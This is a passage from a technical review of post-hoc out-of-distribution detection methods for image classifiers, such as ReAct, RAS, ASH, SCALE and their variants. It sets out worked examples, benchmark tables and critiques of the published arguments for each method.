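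Suppose the profile for the small classifier is (2.2, 1.9, 0.8, 0.5), and tied features share the average of their profile values. The familiar input becomes (2.05, 2.05, 0.65, 0.65), with an energy score of 4.37. The unfamiliar input becomes (2.2, 1.07, 1.07, 1.07), with a score of 3.76, so the familiar input correctly scores higher. The unfamiliar input's large feature is no longer larger than a typical largest feature, and its zeros have become positive, which raises the logits of B and C as well.

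Replacing every activation hardly changes the classifier's accuracy, which goes from 76.17% to 76.04% on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and from 95.06% to 95.03% on CIFAR-10. The predicted label evidently depends mostly on which features are high, and much less on how high they are.

The table gives average AUROC over the near-OOD and far-OOD sets, with the energy score throughout.

| Training set | Network | Energy | ReAct | RAS |
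|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

RAS outperforms ReAct on three of the four, even though ReAct's cap was tuned on outliers. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over plain energy is very small.

RAS also works with distance scores. It gives every input the same set of feature values, so all feature vectors have the same length, which Mahalanobis++ achieves by dividing each vector by its length. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 was 79.5% with the original features, 72.9% with features scaled to length one and 50.0% with RAS. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, where scaling had slightly worsened detection, RAS gave 48.9%, about the same as the original features.

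### Reversed profiles and upward shifts

Guglielmo and Masana use sorted activation profiles to check ReAct's premise that OOD inputs have unusually high activations. Sorting within each image avoids the problem with averaging each feature over a set of similar photographs. The premise holds on the ImageNet ResNet-50, where the largest activations of OOD images lie above the ID profile and the smallest lie below it. On CIFAR-10, however, the largest OOD activations lie below the ID profile and the smallest lie above it.

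CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 follow the CIFAR-10 pattern on average. All three tests use a ResNet-18, so Guglielmo and Masana suspect that the pattern depends more on the model than on the dataset. ReAct still improved detection slightly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and unusually high OOD activations can't easily explain those gains.

The two halves of RAS were also tested separately. One only lowers features that exceed the profile value for their rank, and the other only raises features that fall below it. If high activations were the only problem, raising the low ones should not help. The figures are percentage-point changes in average AUROC from plain energy.

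| Training set | Raising only | Lowering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.88 | +1.16 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.86 | +1.01 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet-1K | +2.17 | +2.01 | +2.86 |

On both ImageNet tests, raising low features helps at least as much as lowering high ones. Guglielmo and Masana conclude that both directions contribute independently. This is fair for three of the training sets, but on CIFAR-10, raising low features adds almost nothing, and combining it with lowering high ones cancels most of the benefit of lowering. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the full method reduces AUROC by three points.

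On ImageNet-1K, lowering high features rank by rank reduces the average energy score by 0.99 for familiar images and 0.47 for unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them narrows. Sun and colleagues' analysis predicts that the gap should widen under ReAct. ReAct applies one fixed cap instead of lowering features by rank, so this result may not hold for ReAct, but it shows that detection can improve while the average gap narrows.

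Detection improves because the scores also become less spread out. With the full method on ImageNet-1K, the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar images narrows by about a tenth, from 4.85 to 4.39, but the standard deviation falls by 29% for familiar images and 25% for unfamiliar ones, so the two groups overlap less. On CIFAR-10, the gap narrows by more than a third, which offsets nearly all the benefit of the smaller spread. These results fit Zhu and colleagues' argument about variance better than an argument about average activations.

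However, reducing the spread can't be the only way to improve detection. On ImageNet, both VRA's histograms and the sorted profiles indicate that very low activations are more common in unfamiliar images. VRA sets these activations to zero, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, while RAS narrows the gap by raising them to the level of familiar images. Both methods do better than the energy score alone on the ImageNet ResNet-50.

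## ASH and SCALE: pruning and rescaling features from the input alone

ReAct, VRA and RAS compare an input's features with limits or a profile taken from familiar images. ASH, short for activation shaping, compares each feature only with the other features of the same input. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They suspected that the features of large networks contain far more detail than classification needs. If so, removing most of that detail should do little harm to the classifier and might help detection.

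### Three versions of ASH

All three versions begin by finding the p-th percentile of the input's own features and setting every feature below it to zero. With p = 90 and 2,048 features, about 205 survive. The versions differ in what they do with the survivors:

- ASH-P (prune) leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B (binarise) gives them all the same value, s₁/n, where s₁ is the sum of the features before pruning and n is the number of survivors.
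- ASH-S (scale) multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₂ is the sum of the features after pruning.

The detector then computes the logits and, by default, the energy score. It uses only the input and the model, so it requires no training statistics.

In the small classifier, keeping the top two features gives these results (for ASH-B, n counts only nonzero features):

| Version | Familiar features | Score | Unfamiliar features | Score |
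|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 4.41 | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5.01 |
| ASH-P | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4.14 | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5.01 |
| ASH-B | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 6.05 | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5.01 |
| ASH-S | (8.96, 8.96, 0, 0) | 17.93 | (13.59, 0, 0, 0) | 13.59 |

Pruning alone leaves the ranking wrong and slightly widens the gap, because it removes two features from the familiar input and none from the unfamiliar one. ASH-B and ASH-S correct the ranking by adjusting the remaining features to compensate for what pruning removed, which is a third of the familiar input's total and none of the unfamiliar input's.

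Djurisic and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold taken from all the training images. With ASH-S at the 90th percentile on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the fixed threshold gave an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 22.8% for the per-input threshold. They write that the per-input threshold always works better, but at the 99th percentile the fixed threshold had a slightly higher AUROC for both ASH-S and ASH-B.

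One likely reason for the large difference is that a fixed threshold makes the multiplier depend on the overall strength of the features. Suppose an input has weak features of (1.6, 1, 1, 1). A fixed threshold of 1.5 keeps only the first feature, and the multiplier is exp(4.6/1.6), or about 18. Keeping the top two features gives exp(4.6/2.6), or about 6. So a fixed threshold can give inputs with weak features very large scores.

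### What the original tests found

The table shows average FPR95 on the four ImageNet outlier sets that Sun and colleagues used for ReAct, and on six outlier sets for CIFAR. The CIFAR network is a DenseNet.

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.4 | 62.4 | 26.6 | 68.5 |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 45.0 | 26.5 | 62.3 |
| DICE with ReAct | 27.3 | 31.6 | – | – |
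| ASH-P | 50.3 | 57.2 | 23.5 | 64.5 |
| ASH-B | 22.7 | 35.7 | 20.2 | 48.7 |
| ASH-S | 22.8 | 38.7 | 15.1 | 41.4 |

On average, ASH-B and ASH-S beat ReAct in every setting, but on MobileNetV2 they lose to DICE combined with ReAct. Results vary widely between outlier sets. On ResNet-50, ASH-S reduced FPR95 on Textures to 11.9%, against 47.3% for ReAct, but its FPR95 on the scenery images of SUN and Places was four to six points higher than ReAct's. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, ASH-S had an AUROC of 71.6% on Places365, against 77.7% for plain energy.

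ASH-S multiplies the features that survive pruning by the exponential of s₁/s₂. Multiplying by s₁/s₂ itself raised the FPR95 on ImageNet from 22.8% to 36.7%. When Djurisic and colleagues pruned 65% of the features and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10, the FPR95 was 45.4%, still well below plain energy's 58.4%. Much of the useful information must therefore lie in which features are largest. This fits the finding that RAS can replace every value while keeping the order.

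Classification accuracy changes little even when 90% of the features are pruned. ResNet-50 classifies 76.13% of ImageNet images correctly with all its features, 76.01% after losing 65% of them and 74.98% after losing 90%. At 99%, accuracy drops to 64.98%. These figures apply to both ASH-P and ASH-S. ASH-B, by contrast, is most accurate when it removes 80% to 90% of the features. With no pruning, it would set every feature to the same value and make the classifier useless.

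ASH works best on the features just before the last layer. When Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH-S to the third of ResNet-50's four blocks, accuracy dropped to 5% and FPR95 rose to 98.5%. ASH can also be combined with other scores, with mixed results. It reduced the FPR95 of MSP from 64.8% to 37.9% on ImageNet but made no difference on CIFAR-10.

Users only have to choose the pruning level. For ASH-S on ImageNet, FPR95 stayed between 22.8% and 31.6% for levels from 70% to 95%, so a rough choice still improves on plain energy. But the best level varied from 65% for ASH-B on ImageNet to 95% for both ASH-B and ASH-S on CIFAR-10. Djurisic and colleagues report the best-performing levels without describing a separate validation set, and OpenOOD chooses the level using validation outliers. So although ASH needs no training data, its tuning can still depend on outliers.

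### SCALE keeps the small features

Djurisic and colleagues had no firm explanation of why ASH works, and their paper invites other researchers to supply one. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) took this up in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*. They concluded that the multiplier does the work and that pruning gets in its way. Their method, SCALE, uses the same multiplier as ASH-S but applies it to every feature:

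z′ = exp(r) · z, where r = Σ_i z_i / Σ_{i: z_i > P_p} z_i

P_p is the p-th percentile of the input's features, so r is the total activation divided by the sum of the largest activations. For rectified features, r measures how evenly the activation is spread. It equals 1 when the largest features hold all the activation, and approaches 1/(1 − p), with p written as a fraction, when all features are nearly equal.

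In the small example, again with the top two features in the denominator, r is 6/4 = 1.5 for the familiar input and 5/5 = 1 for the unfamiliar one. The familiar input's logits are multiplied by 4.48 and the unfamiliar input's by 2.72. Their energy scores become 17.94 and 13.59, so the familiar input now scores higher. ASH-S gave 17.93 and 13.59, so pruning makes almost no difference here once the multiplier is applied.

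On the OpenOOD tests for ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and p = 85, the AUROC results were as follows:

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 76.18 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | 75.58 |
| ASH-S | 79.6 | 96.5 | 75.51 |
| SCALE | 81.4 | 96.5 | 76.18 |

Nearly all of SCALE's advantage over ASH-S is on near-OOD images. Xu and colleagues write that SCALE wins on every dataset, but ASH-S was slightly better on Textures, at 97.9% against 97.6%. SCALE reduced FPR95 from 15.1% to 12.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 41.4% to 39.0% for CIFAR-100.

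They also say that SCALE cannot change the predicted label, because it multiplies all the features by the same positive number. This is strictly true only if the last layer has no bias. With a bias, the logits become exp(r)Wz + b, so a class that had the highest logit only because of its bias could lose first place. Accuracy did not change in their ImageNet test, so the exception seems to matter little.

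### The case against pruning

The argument for SCALE has four steps:

1. Before the final ReLU, an input's features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs have different values of μ and σ.
2. The ratio μ/σ is higher for familiar inputs.
3. The largest features therefore hold a smaller share of the total in familiar inputs, which makes r larger for them.
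4. Pruning therefore takes a larger share away from familiar inputs and lowers their scores more, whereas scaling raises their scores more.

The evidence that features are normally distributed comes from a chi-square test on six datasets, which gave average p-values between 0.08 and 0.30. Xu and colleagues count any average above 0.05 as support. But if the features were normal, the p-values should average about 0.5, so the features of many inputs probably fit a normal distribution poorly. Their evidence on the ratio μ/σ comes from measurements of an ImageNet network, where familiar images did have higher values.

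The third step is sounder than its published proof. With γ = μ/σ, and φ and Φ again the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, the expected share held by the largest features is

Q_p/Q = (1 − p)(γ + C) / (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)), where C = φ(t)/(1 − p) and Φ(t) = p

Here Q is the total activation and Q_p is the sum of the activations above the percentile. At p = 0.85, the share Q_p/Q is 35% for γ = 1 and 44% for γ = 0.5. The corresponding values of r are 2.8 and 2.3, which give multipliers of about 17 and 10.

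To prove that the share always falls as γ rises, Xu and colleagues drop one term and use an approximation that holds only when C is small compared with γ, although their conclusion requires C to be large enough. Neither step is necessary, because the derivative of the share with respect to γ has the same sign as φ(γ) − CΦ(γ), which is negative whenever the percentile cut lies above zero. So, given the first two premises, r is larger for familiar inputs at every percentile that removes some active features.

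The formula doesn't explain why detection gets worse when p is too high, though. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC rises up to the 85th percentile and then falls. They suggest that r becomes unreliable when its denominator includes very few features. This is more plausible than their other explanation, that C falls at about the 95th percentile, because C is the hazard rate of the normal distribution, which only rises with p.

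The step from features to scores is the weakest. It relies on Sun and colleagues' reasoning that logits change in proportion to features, but pruning does not necessarily have this effect. In the small example, pruning removes a third of the familiar input's activation but leaves its top logit at 4, because the removed features contributed only to other classes' logits.

The direct evidence on pruning is mixed too. Xu and colleagues report that AUROC falls steadily as they prune more. But Djurisic and colleagues found that ASH-P, which only prunes, raised the average AUROC of an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 86.2% to 89.0%. Guglielmo and Masana found a rise from 84.0% to 85.4% for the same kind of network on the OpenOOD sets.

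### A condition that fails in three of four set-ups

Guglielmo and Masana measured μ/σ in the four main OpenOOD set-ups and found that it was higher for familiar inputs in only one of them. That one is presumably the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, the kind of network that SCALE's premises came from. The other three set-ups use the ResNet-18 networks with reversed activation profiles. In these networks, activation tends to be spread more evenly for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so r is usually larger for the unfamiliar ones. Guglielmo and Masana confirmed this for most percentiles. SCALE therefore tends to raise the scores of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar ones, and by the original argument, pruning should separate the two groups better than scaling does.

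Their detection results don't follow the prediction so neatly. The figures are average AUROC, with settings tuned on outliers.

| Training set | μ/σ condition | Energy | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fails | 90.0 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fails | 80.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-200 | Fails | 87.5 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | Presumably holds | 84.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 90.4 |

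Scaling harms detection on CIFAR-10, as the failed condition implies, but it helps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, where the condition also fails. The tuning may explain these gains, since the reversal applies to most percentiles but not all, and tuning could pick a percentile where scaling still works.

Pruning matters less than either side of the dispute implies. By itself, it changes AUROC by between −0.5 and +1.4 points. Added to scaling, it lowers AUROC by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet-1K, and raises it by only 0.2 on each of the other two. The multiplier has a much larger effect, between −4.8 and +6.4 points. For a new network, whether r is larger for familiar inputs therefore matters more than whether to prune, and checking this requires some unfamiliar inputs.

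### Why negative features break the ratio

Everything so far assumes rectified features, which are never negative. Only two of the ten high-accuracy ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have such features. In vision transformers, a normalisation step centres the features around zero before the last layer.

Suppose an input has the features (3, 2, −1, −2.5) and the detector again uses the top two. The total is 1.5 and the two largest values sum to 5, so r = 1.5/5 = 0.3. For rectified features, r is always at least 1. Here r is low because the positive and negative features nearly cancel in the total, not because a few features dominate; all four are fairly large in magnitude. If the last feature were −4, r would be zero, and if it were lower still, r would be negative.

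When a network's features are centred around zero, the numerator of r is often close to zero whatever the shape of the activations. Kim and colleagues plotted r for ViT-B/16 and Swin-B and found that it no longer separated familiar from unfamiliar images, and was sometimes larger for the unfamiliar ones.

Another problem is that ASH prunes by value rather than magnitude. It turns (3, 2, −1, −2.5) into (3, 2, 0, 0), discarding the feature with the second-largest magnitude. Djurisic and colleagues chose this deliberately, assuming that a ReLU had already removed negative values or soon would. Without a ReLU, ASH-P discards a lot of evidence, which probably explains why it did so much worse than guessing on ViT-B/16.

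### ReLU, logit scaling and absolute values

One remedy is to apply a ReLU only when computing r, leaving the features unchanged. The example becomes (3, 2, 0, 0), which gives r = 1. The ratio is back in its proper range, but half the features no longer affect it.

Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, move the multiplier to the logits and square the ratio instead of taking its exponential:

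S(x) = log Σ_k exp(r² f_k)

Kim and colleagues describe this method, LTS, as computing r from features that have passed through a ReLU. In the small classifier, r² is 2.25 for the familiar input and 1 for the unfamiliar one. Their scores are 9.11 and 5.01, so the familiar input scores higher, as it should.

Djurisic and colleagues present LTS as safer than SCALE because it doesn't change the features and so cannot affect accuracy. The practical difference is small, because multiplying the features has the same effect as multiplying the logits except on the bias, and SCALE's accuracy did not fall in its own tests. In detection, LTS was slightly better than SCALE on the CIFAR tests, with an FPR95 of 12.1% against 12.6% for CIFAR-10 and 37.6% against 39.0% for CIFAR-100. On the OpenOOD tests for ImageNet, they performed about equally.

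Kim and colleagues keep the information from negative features by taking absolute values throughout:

r_abs = Σ_i |z_i| / Σ_{i: |z_i| > P_p,abs} |z_i|

P_p,abs is the p-th percentile of the absolute values. For (3, 2, −1, −2.5), the absolute values sum to 8.5, the two strongest features are 3 and −2.5, and r_abs = 8.5/5.5 ≈ 1.55. On rectified features, r_abs equals r, so this Absolute Fix changes nothing on a ResNet. It should help elsewhere because unfamiliar images tend to produce more extreme activations on both sides of zero, and the ReLU version uses only the positive ones.

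The table gives average AUROC over the five OpenOOD sets for seven ImageNet networks with negative features. The last two columns show SCALE with each correction.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Max logit | SCALE | With ReLU | With absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 79.3 | 64.2 | 72.2 | 63.6 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 81.8 | 72.8 | 78.1 | 51.2 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.6 | 72.1 | 77.1 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
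| ConvNeXt-B | 80.3 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 64.3 | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| DeiT3-B | 83.0 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 80.9 |
| BEiTv2-B | 83.8 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 66.8 | 75.4 | 81.2 |
| Average | 81.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 | 63.7 | 76.3 | 80.6 |

Absolute values beat the ReLU on every network, and the average gain over plain energy is more than ten points. The corrected ratio contributes only about a third of that gain. The rest comes from scaling up the logits, which brings the energy score closer to the maximum logit score. Kim and colleagues prove that a larger multiplier makes the top logit a larger share of the energy score, and they find that after scaling, the top logit accounts for nearly all of the score. In the small example, it accounts for 17.93 of the familiar input's 17.94. Multiplying every input's logits by the same large number would therefore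 turn the energy score into the maximum logit score, which already averages 76.9%. SCALE with a ReLU does no better on average than the maximum logit.

The corrected method also does no better on average than MSP, which beats it on four of the seven networks. So the Absolute Fix corrects a fault in SCALE but doesn't make it a strong detector on these models. The explanation based on extreme activations is also incomplete, because the largest improvement over the ReLU version is on EfficientNet-B1, whose features cannot go far below zero and so don't have the two-sided pattern. Kim and colleagues then combine r_abs with Anti-coherence, which uses the last-layer weights.

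Neither correction requires any training data, though the user still has to choose p.

### A different percentile for each input

SCALE computes r from the same percentage of features for every input. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) varies that percentage with how unfamiliar the input looks. Counting more features as "largest" increases the denominator, which makes r smaller. In the small example, the familiar input has an r of 3 if only its top feature counts, 1.5 with the top two and 1.2 with the top three. A detector can therefore reduce the multiplier for inputs that look unfamiliar by counting more of their features.

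The suspicion comes from a test of stability. AdaSCALE works in four steps:

1. It changes a small share of the pixel values slightly and runs the altered image through the network.
2. It adds up how far the largest features have moved, giving Q = Σ |z_i^ε − z_i|, where z^ε denotes the features of the altered image.
3. It computes Q′ = λQ + C_o, where C_o is the sum of the largest features' new values with any negative ones set to zero.
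4. It finds the share of familiar validation images whose Q′ is no higher, and sets the percentile from that share.

Regmi found that the largest features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 moved considerably more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. However, Q varies a lot from image to image. The added term C_o, which tends to be higher for familiar images, limits the influence of a misleading Q.

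Unlike ODIN, AdaSCALE changes only a few unimportant pixels, and it does so to check whether the features stay stable. It uses a gradient to find those pixels, but Regmi reports that randomly chosen pixels work about as well. The backward pass therefore seems unnecessary, though the method still needs the second forward pass.

AdaSCALE has two versions, one that multiplies the features and one that multiplies the logits. Independent tests disagree about how much it improves on SCALE. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana measured an AUROC of 91.6% for the better version and 90.4% for SCALE, while Kim and colleagues measured 89.8% for AdaSCALE and 90.2% for SCALE. Both found large gains over SCALE on ViT-B/16. On CIFAR-10, where r tends to favour unfamiliar inputs, adapting the percentile did not solve the problem. Guglielmo and Masana report 86.7% and 77.8% for the two versions,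 both below the 90.0% of plain energy.

The comparison with validation images requires some in-distribution data, but Regmi found that ten images were enough, and they need not come from the training set.

### Statistics from before pooling

Most convolutional networks end with a pooling step. The last convolutional layer produces a small grid of activations for each channel, and pooling replaces each grid with its average, which becomes one feature. Averaging discards information. For example, a channel with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (4, 0, 0, 0) both have an average of 1, but their maximums are 1 and 4.

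Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, build a multiplier from the grids. For each channel i they take a statistic a_i, which can be the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum. They cap each value at c, add the results and multiply an existing score by the sum:

S′(x) = S(x) · Σ_i min(a_i, c)

Unlike SCALE's multiplier, this one grows with the overall strength of the activations. If the small example's features are the channel means and c is 2.5, the multipliers are 6 for the familiar input and 2.5 for the unfamiliar one. The energy scores become 26.4 and 12.5, which correctly ranks the familiar input higher. The cap prevents a single extreme channel from inflating the multiplier, but the method still assumes that familiar images have stronger activations overall, an assumption that failed badly for GradNorm on Swin.

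The table gives average FPR95, with ResNet-18 for the CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 35.5 | 70.2 | 57.5 |
| SCALE | 21.1 | 48.1 | 21.9 |
| Catalyst, mean | 24.9 | 52.9 | 28.4 |
| Catalyst, maximum | 16.6 | 46.0 | 29.9 |
| Catalyst, mean, with ReAct | 19.9 | 41.9 | 17.0 |
| Catalyst, maximum, with ReAct | 13.2 | 34.7 | 17.6 |

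Hassan and colleagues attribute the improvement to information that pooling discards. The CIFAR results support this, because the maximum does clearly better than the channel mean, which is the feature that pooling passes on. On ImageNet, however, the mean does slightly better than the maximum, so the improvement there must come from multiplying by a capped sum of features, which any detector could do after pooling.

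Catalyst performs worse than SCALE on ImageNet unless it is combined with ReAct, which sets its cap from the activations of familiar images. The strongest results in the table therefore depend on training data, unlike those of ASH and SCALE. Catalyst's own cap c is also fixed rather than computed from each input, so setting it requires some idea of how large the channel statistics normally are.

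## Why results change from one model or test set to another

ASH-S is among the best methods on an ImageNet ResNet-50 but does far worse than guessing on a vision transformer. Few detectors vary this much, but all of them change rank when the network, its training or the test images change. Part of the reason is that AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution input, that the scores put in the right order. A method can therefore move each group's average score in the intended direction and still put more pairs in the wrong order.

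### Corrected and spoiled pairs

An enhancing method changes AUROC only by changing the order of some ID–OOD pairs. It corrects a pair if the OOD input used to score higher and the ID input now does, and it spoils a pair if the order changes the other way. Wang and Xiao state the result as an identity, which is exact as long as no two scores are tied:

change in AUROC = Pr(corrected) − Pr(spoiled)

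ReAct's cap can do both at once. The table shows a cap of 2.5 applied to the small classifier's two usual inputs and to two new ones.

| Input | Features | Energy before | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 4.41 | 4.41 |
| ID 2 | (4, 1, 1, 0) | 5.07 | 3.77 |
| OOD 1 | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5.01 | 2.65 |
| OOD 2 | (2.4, 2.4, 0, 0) | 4.89 | 4.89 |

Before the cap, ID 2 scores above both OOD inputs and ID 1 scores above neither, so AUROC is 50%. The cap puts ID 1 above OOD 1, but it also puts ID 2 below OOD 2, because it reduces ID 2's one large feature and OOD 2 has no features above the cap. AUROC therefore stays at 50%, even though the mean ID score goes from about 0.2 below the mean OOD score to about 0.3 above it. Judged by averages, as in the original argument for ReAct, this would be an improvement.

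The example also shows how much the cap's effect depends on the test set. The same cap would raise AUROC from 50% to 100% if every OOD input resembled OOD 1, but lower it from 50% to 0% if they all resembled OOD 2.

A very small change can reorder only pairs whose scores were almost equal. Wang and Xiao make this precise for a score of the form s + ηr, where r is the direction of the change and η its size. Under some smoothness conditions, AUROC starts to change at the rate

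p(0) · E[r(ID) − r(OOD) | equal scores]

where p(0) is the density of pairs with equal scores. What happens to all the other pairs doesn't matter at first. To test this, they moved features slightly away from the nearest class centre, and further when the classifier was less confident. In 14 of 15 runs, the average over the 5% of pairs with the closest scores correctly predicted whether AUROC would rise or fall. On the three datasets to which they transferred the procedure, the average over all pairs pointed the wrong way. The AUROC changes were tiny, at most about 0.2 points, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't offer a better detector. Anyone who wants to repeat the check on another network also needs some substitute outliers.

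### Why no method can promise a gain

Wang and Xiao also prove that changing the order in which a score ranks inputs lowers AUROC for some choice of ID and OOD distributions. Suppose x scored above y before the change and no longer does. If every ID input is x and every OOD input is y, AUROC falls from 100% to zero, or to 50% if the two scores are now tied. A method that never lowers AUROC must therefore keep every pair in its original order, so, ties aside, it can never raise AUROC either.

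This result is weaker than it may sound, because distributions made of a single image don't occur in practice and the theorem doesn't show how often a method fails on real ones. The same proof with x and y swapped shows that every change of order also raises AUROC for some distributions. The theorem isn't specific to enhancing methods, since replacing MSP with GEN also changes the order of some inputs. It rules out a guarantee for all outliers, but a method may still help against the outliers that a particular user will meet.

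Wang and Xiao's own experiment is a more practical warning. They moved each input's features in small steps towards regions where training features concentrate, and scored the input by the highest class affinity it reached, so the steps could never lower a score. One version pulled the features towards many classes at once, and the other pulled them only towards the best-fitting class at each step. The table gives the change in AUROC after five steps.

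| Training set | AUROC before | Many classes at once | Best-fitting class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 71.8 | −5.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.4 | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.3 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 88.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

The second version of the rule was chosen on ImageNet-1K, where it also helped on held-out images. Applied unchanged to the other three datasets, it lowered AUROC in all nine runs. The best-fitting class never changed in any of the 20,205 cases checked, so the drop was not caused by features drifting towards the wrong class. AUROC fell because the rule raised OOD scores past ID scores more often than it raised ID scores past OOD scores.

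### The best shape depends on the outliers

Instead of testing one rule on many outliers, a designer can start from a set of outliers and calculate the best rule for them. The optimised shaping of Zhao and colleagues, with its separate multiplier for each interval of feature values, can be fitted this way. Let a_k be the average contribution of interval k to the top logit for ID inputs, and b_k the same for OOD inputs. The best vector of multipliers, θ, is then

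θ ∝ a − b

Without outliers, this becomes θ ∝ a, which loses nothing if b equals a times a positive constant below 1. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, b pointed in nearly the same direction as a for seven of eight outlier sets, with cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. For the eighth, handwritten digits, the cosine was 0.84, but b was less than half as long as a. On every set except ImageNet-O, multipliers computed without outliers had an AUROC within half a percentage point of those fitted to the test outliers. On ImageNet-O, they scored 59.3%, compared with 70.2% for the fitted multipliers.

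The approximation should fail on ImageNet-O. There, b is 91% as long as a and almost parallel to it, so a − b is small and comes largely from the slight difference in direction. With the published cosine of 0.99, the ideal multipliers point roughly 50 degrees away from a. A designer therefore most needs to know b when outliers closely resemble familiar images, yet Zhao and colleagues considered these outliers safe to leave out.

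Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which extends a 2025 conference paper, make the assumption about outliers explicit. They treat the shaped feature Z̃ as a random function of the original feature Z, and look for the one that minimises

−[KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)] + α[I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y)]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of Z̃ for ID and OOD inputs, Y labels each input as ID or OOD, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first bracket rewards separation. The second penalises detail that Z̃ keeps from Z, unless that detail helps to tell ID from OOD, and α sets the strength of this compression. Mondal and colleagues assume that features are independent and that ID features are Gaussian, then solve the problem numerically for three kinds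 of outlier and plot the average of Z̃ for each value of Z.

| Assumed OOD features | Small features | Large features | Similar existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with a different mean | Mostly kept | Level off if α is high, fall if it is low | ReAct (high α), Zhao and colleagues (low α) |
| Laplacian, with heavier tails | Set to zero | Level off or fall | VRA, ASH |
| Inverse Gaussian, far from the ID mean | Set to zero | Level off if α is high, fall if it is low | VRA, ASH |

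On this interpretation, using ReAct implicitly assumes that outlier features are Gaussian, while using VRA assumes that they have heavier tails. However, the calculated curves match the methods only in shape. The calculation treats each feature separately, whereas ASH prunes a feature by comparing it with the others in the same input. Several different assumptions can also produce similar curves.

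To avoid relying on one assumption, Mondal and colleagues propose PLF, a piecewise linear function flexible enough to approximate all three shapes. It has seven settings, which they tune on validation outliers. Its average AUROC on the OpenOOD tests was 91.4% for CIFAR-10, 80.6% for CIFAR-100, 89.6% for ImageNet-200 and 89.0% for ImageNet-1K, and it was the only method in their comparison to rank in the top three on all four. The comparison leaves out SCALE, which scored 90.4% on the same ImageNet-1K test in Guglielmo and Masana's experiments. PLF also still depends on an assumption about outliers, because the tuning images determine its shape. For ImageNet-1K, these images came from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the test sets.

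### The same method on different architectures

Guglielmo and Masana tested feature-enhancing methods on five ImageNet networks, using the energy score in every test. If a method had settings to tune, they tuned them on outliers. The figures are AUROC averaged over the five OpenOOD sets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 84.03 | 76.76 | 69.36 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
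| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 77.87 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| ASH-B | 88.75 | 47.50 | 31.01 | 65.33 | 52.57 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 32.59 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 60.10 | 65.22 | 68.64 |
| RAS | 86.55 | 83.78 | 83.31 | 84.86 | 81.48 |

The ranking of the enhancing methods on ResNet-50 is almost the reverse of their ranking on ViT-B/16. Every network except ResNet-50 has negative features, which break the ratio that ASH-S and SCALE use. RAS and ReAct are the two weakest enhancing methods on ResNet-50, but they are the only ones that improve on the plain energy score everywhere in the table.

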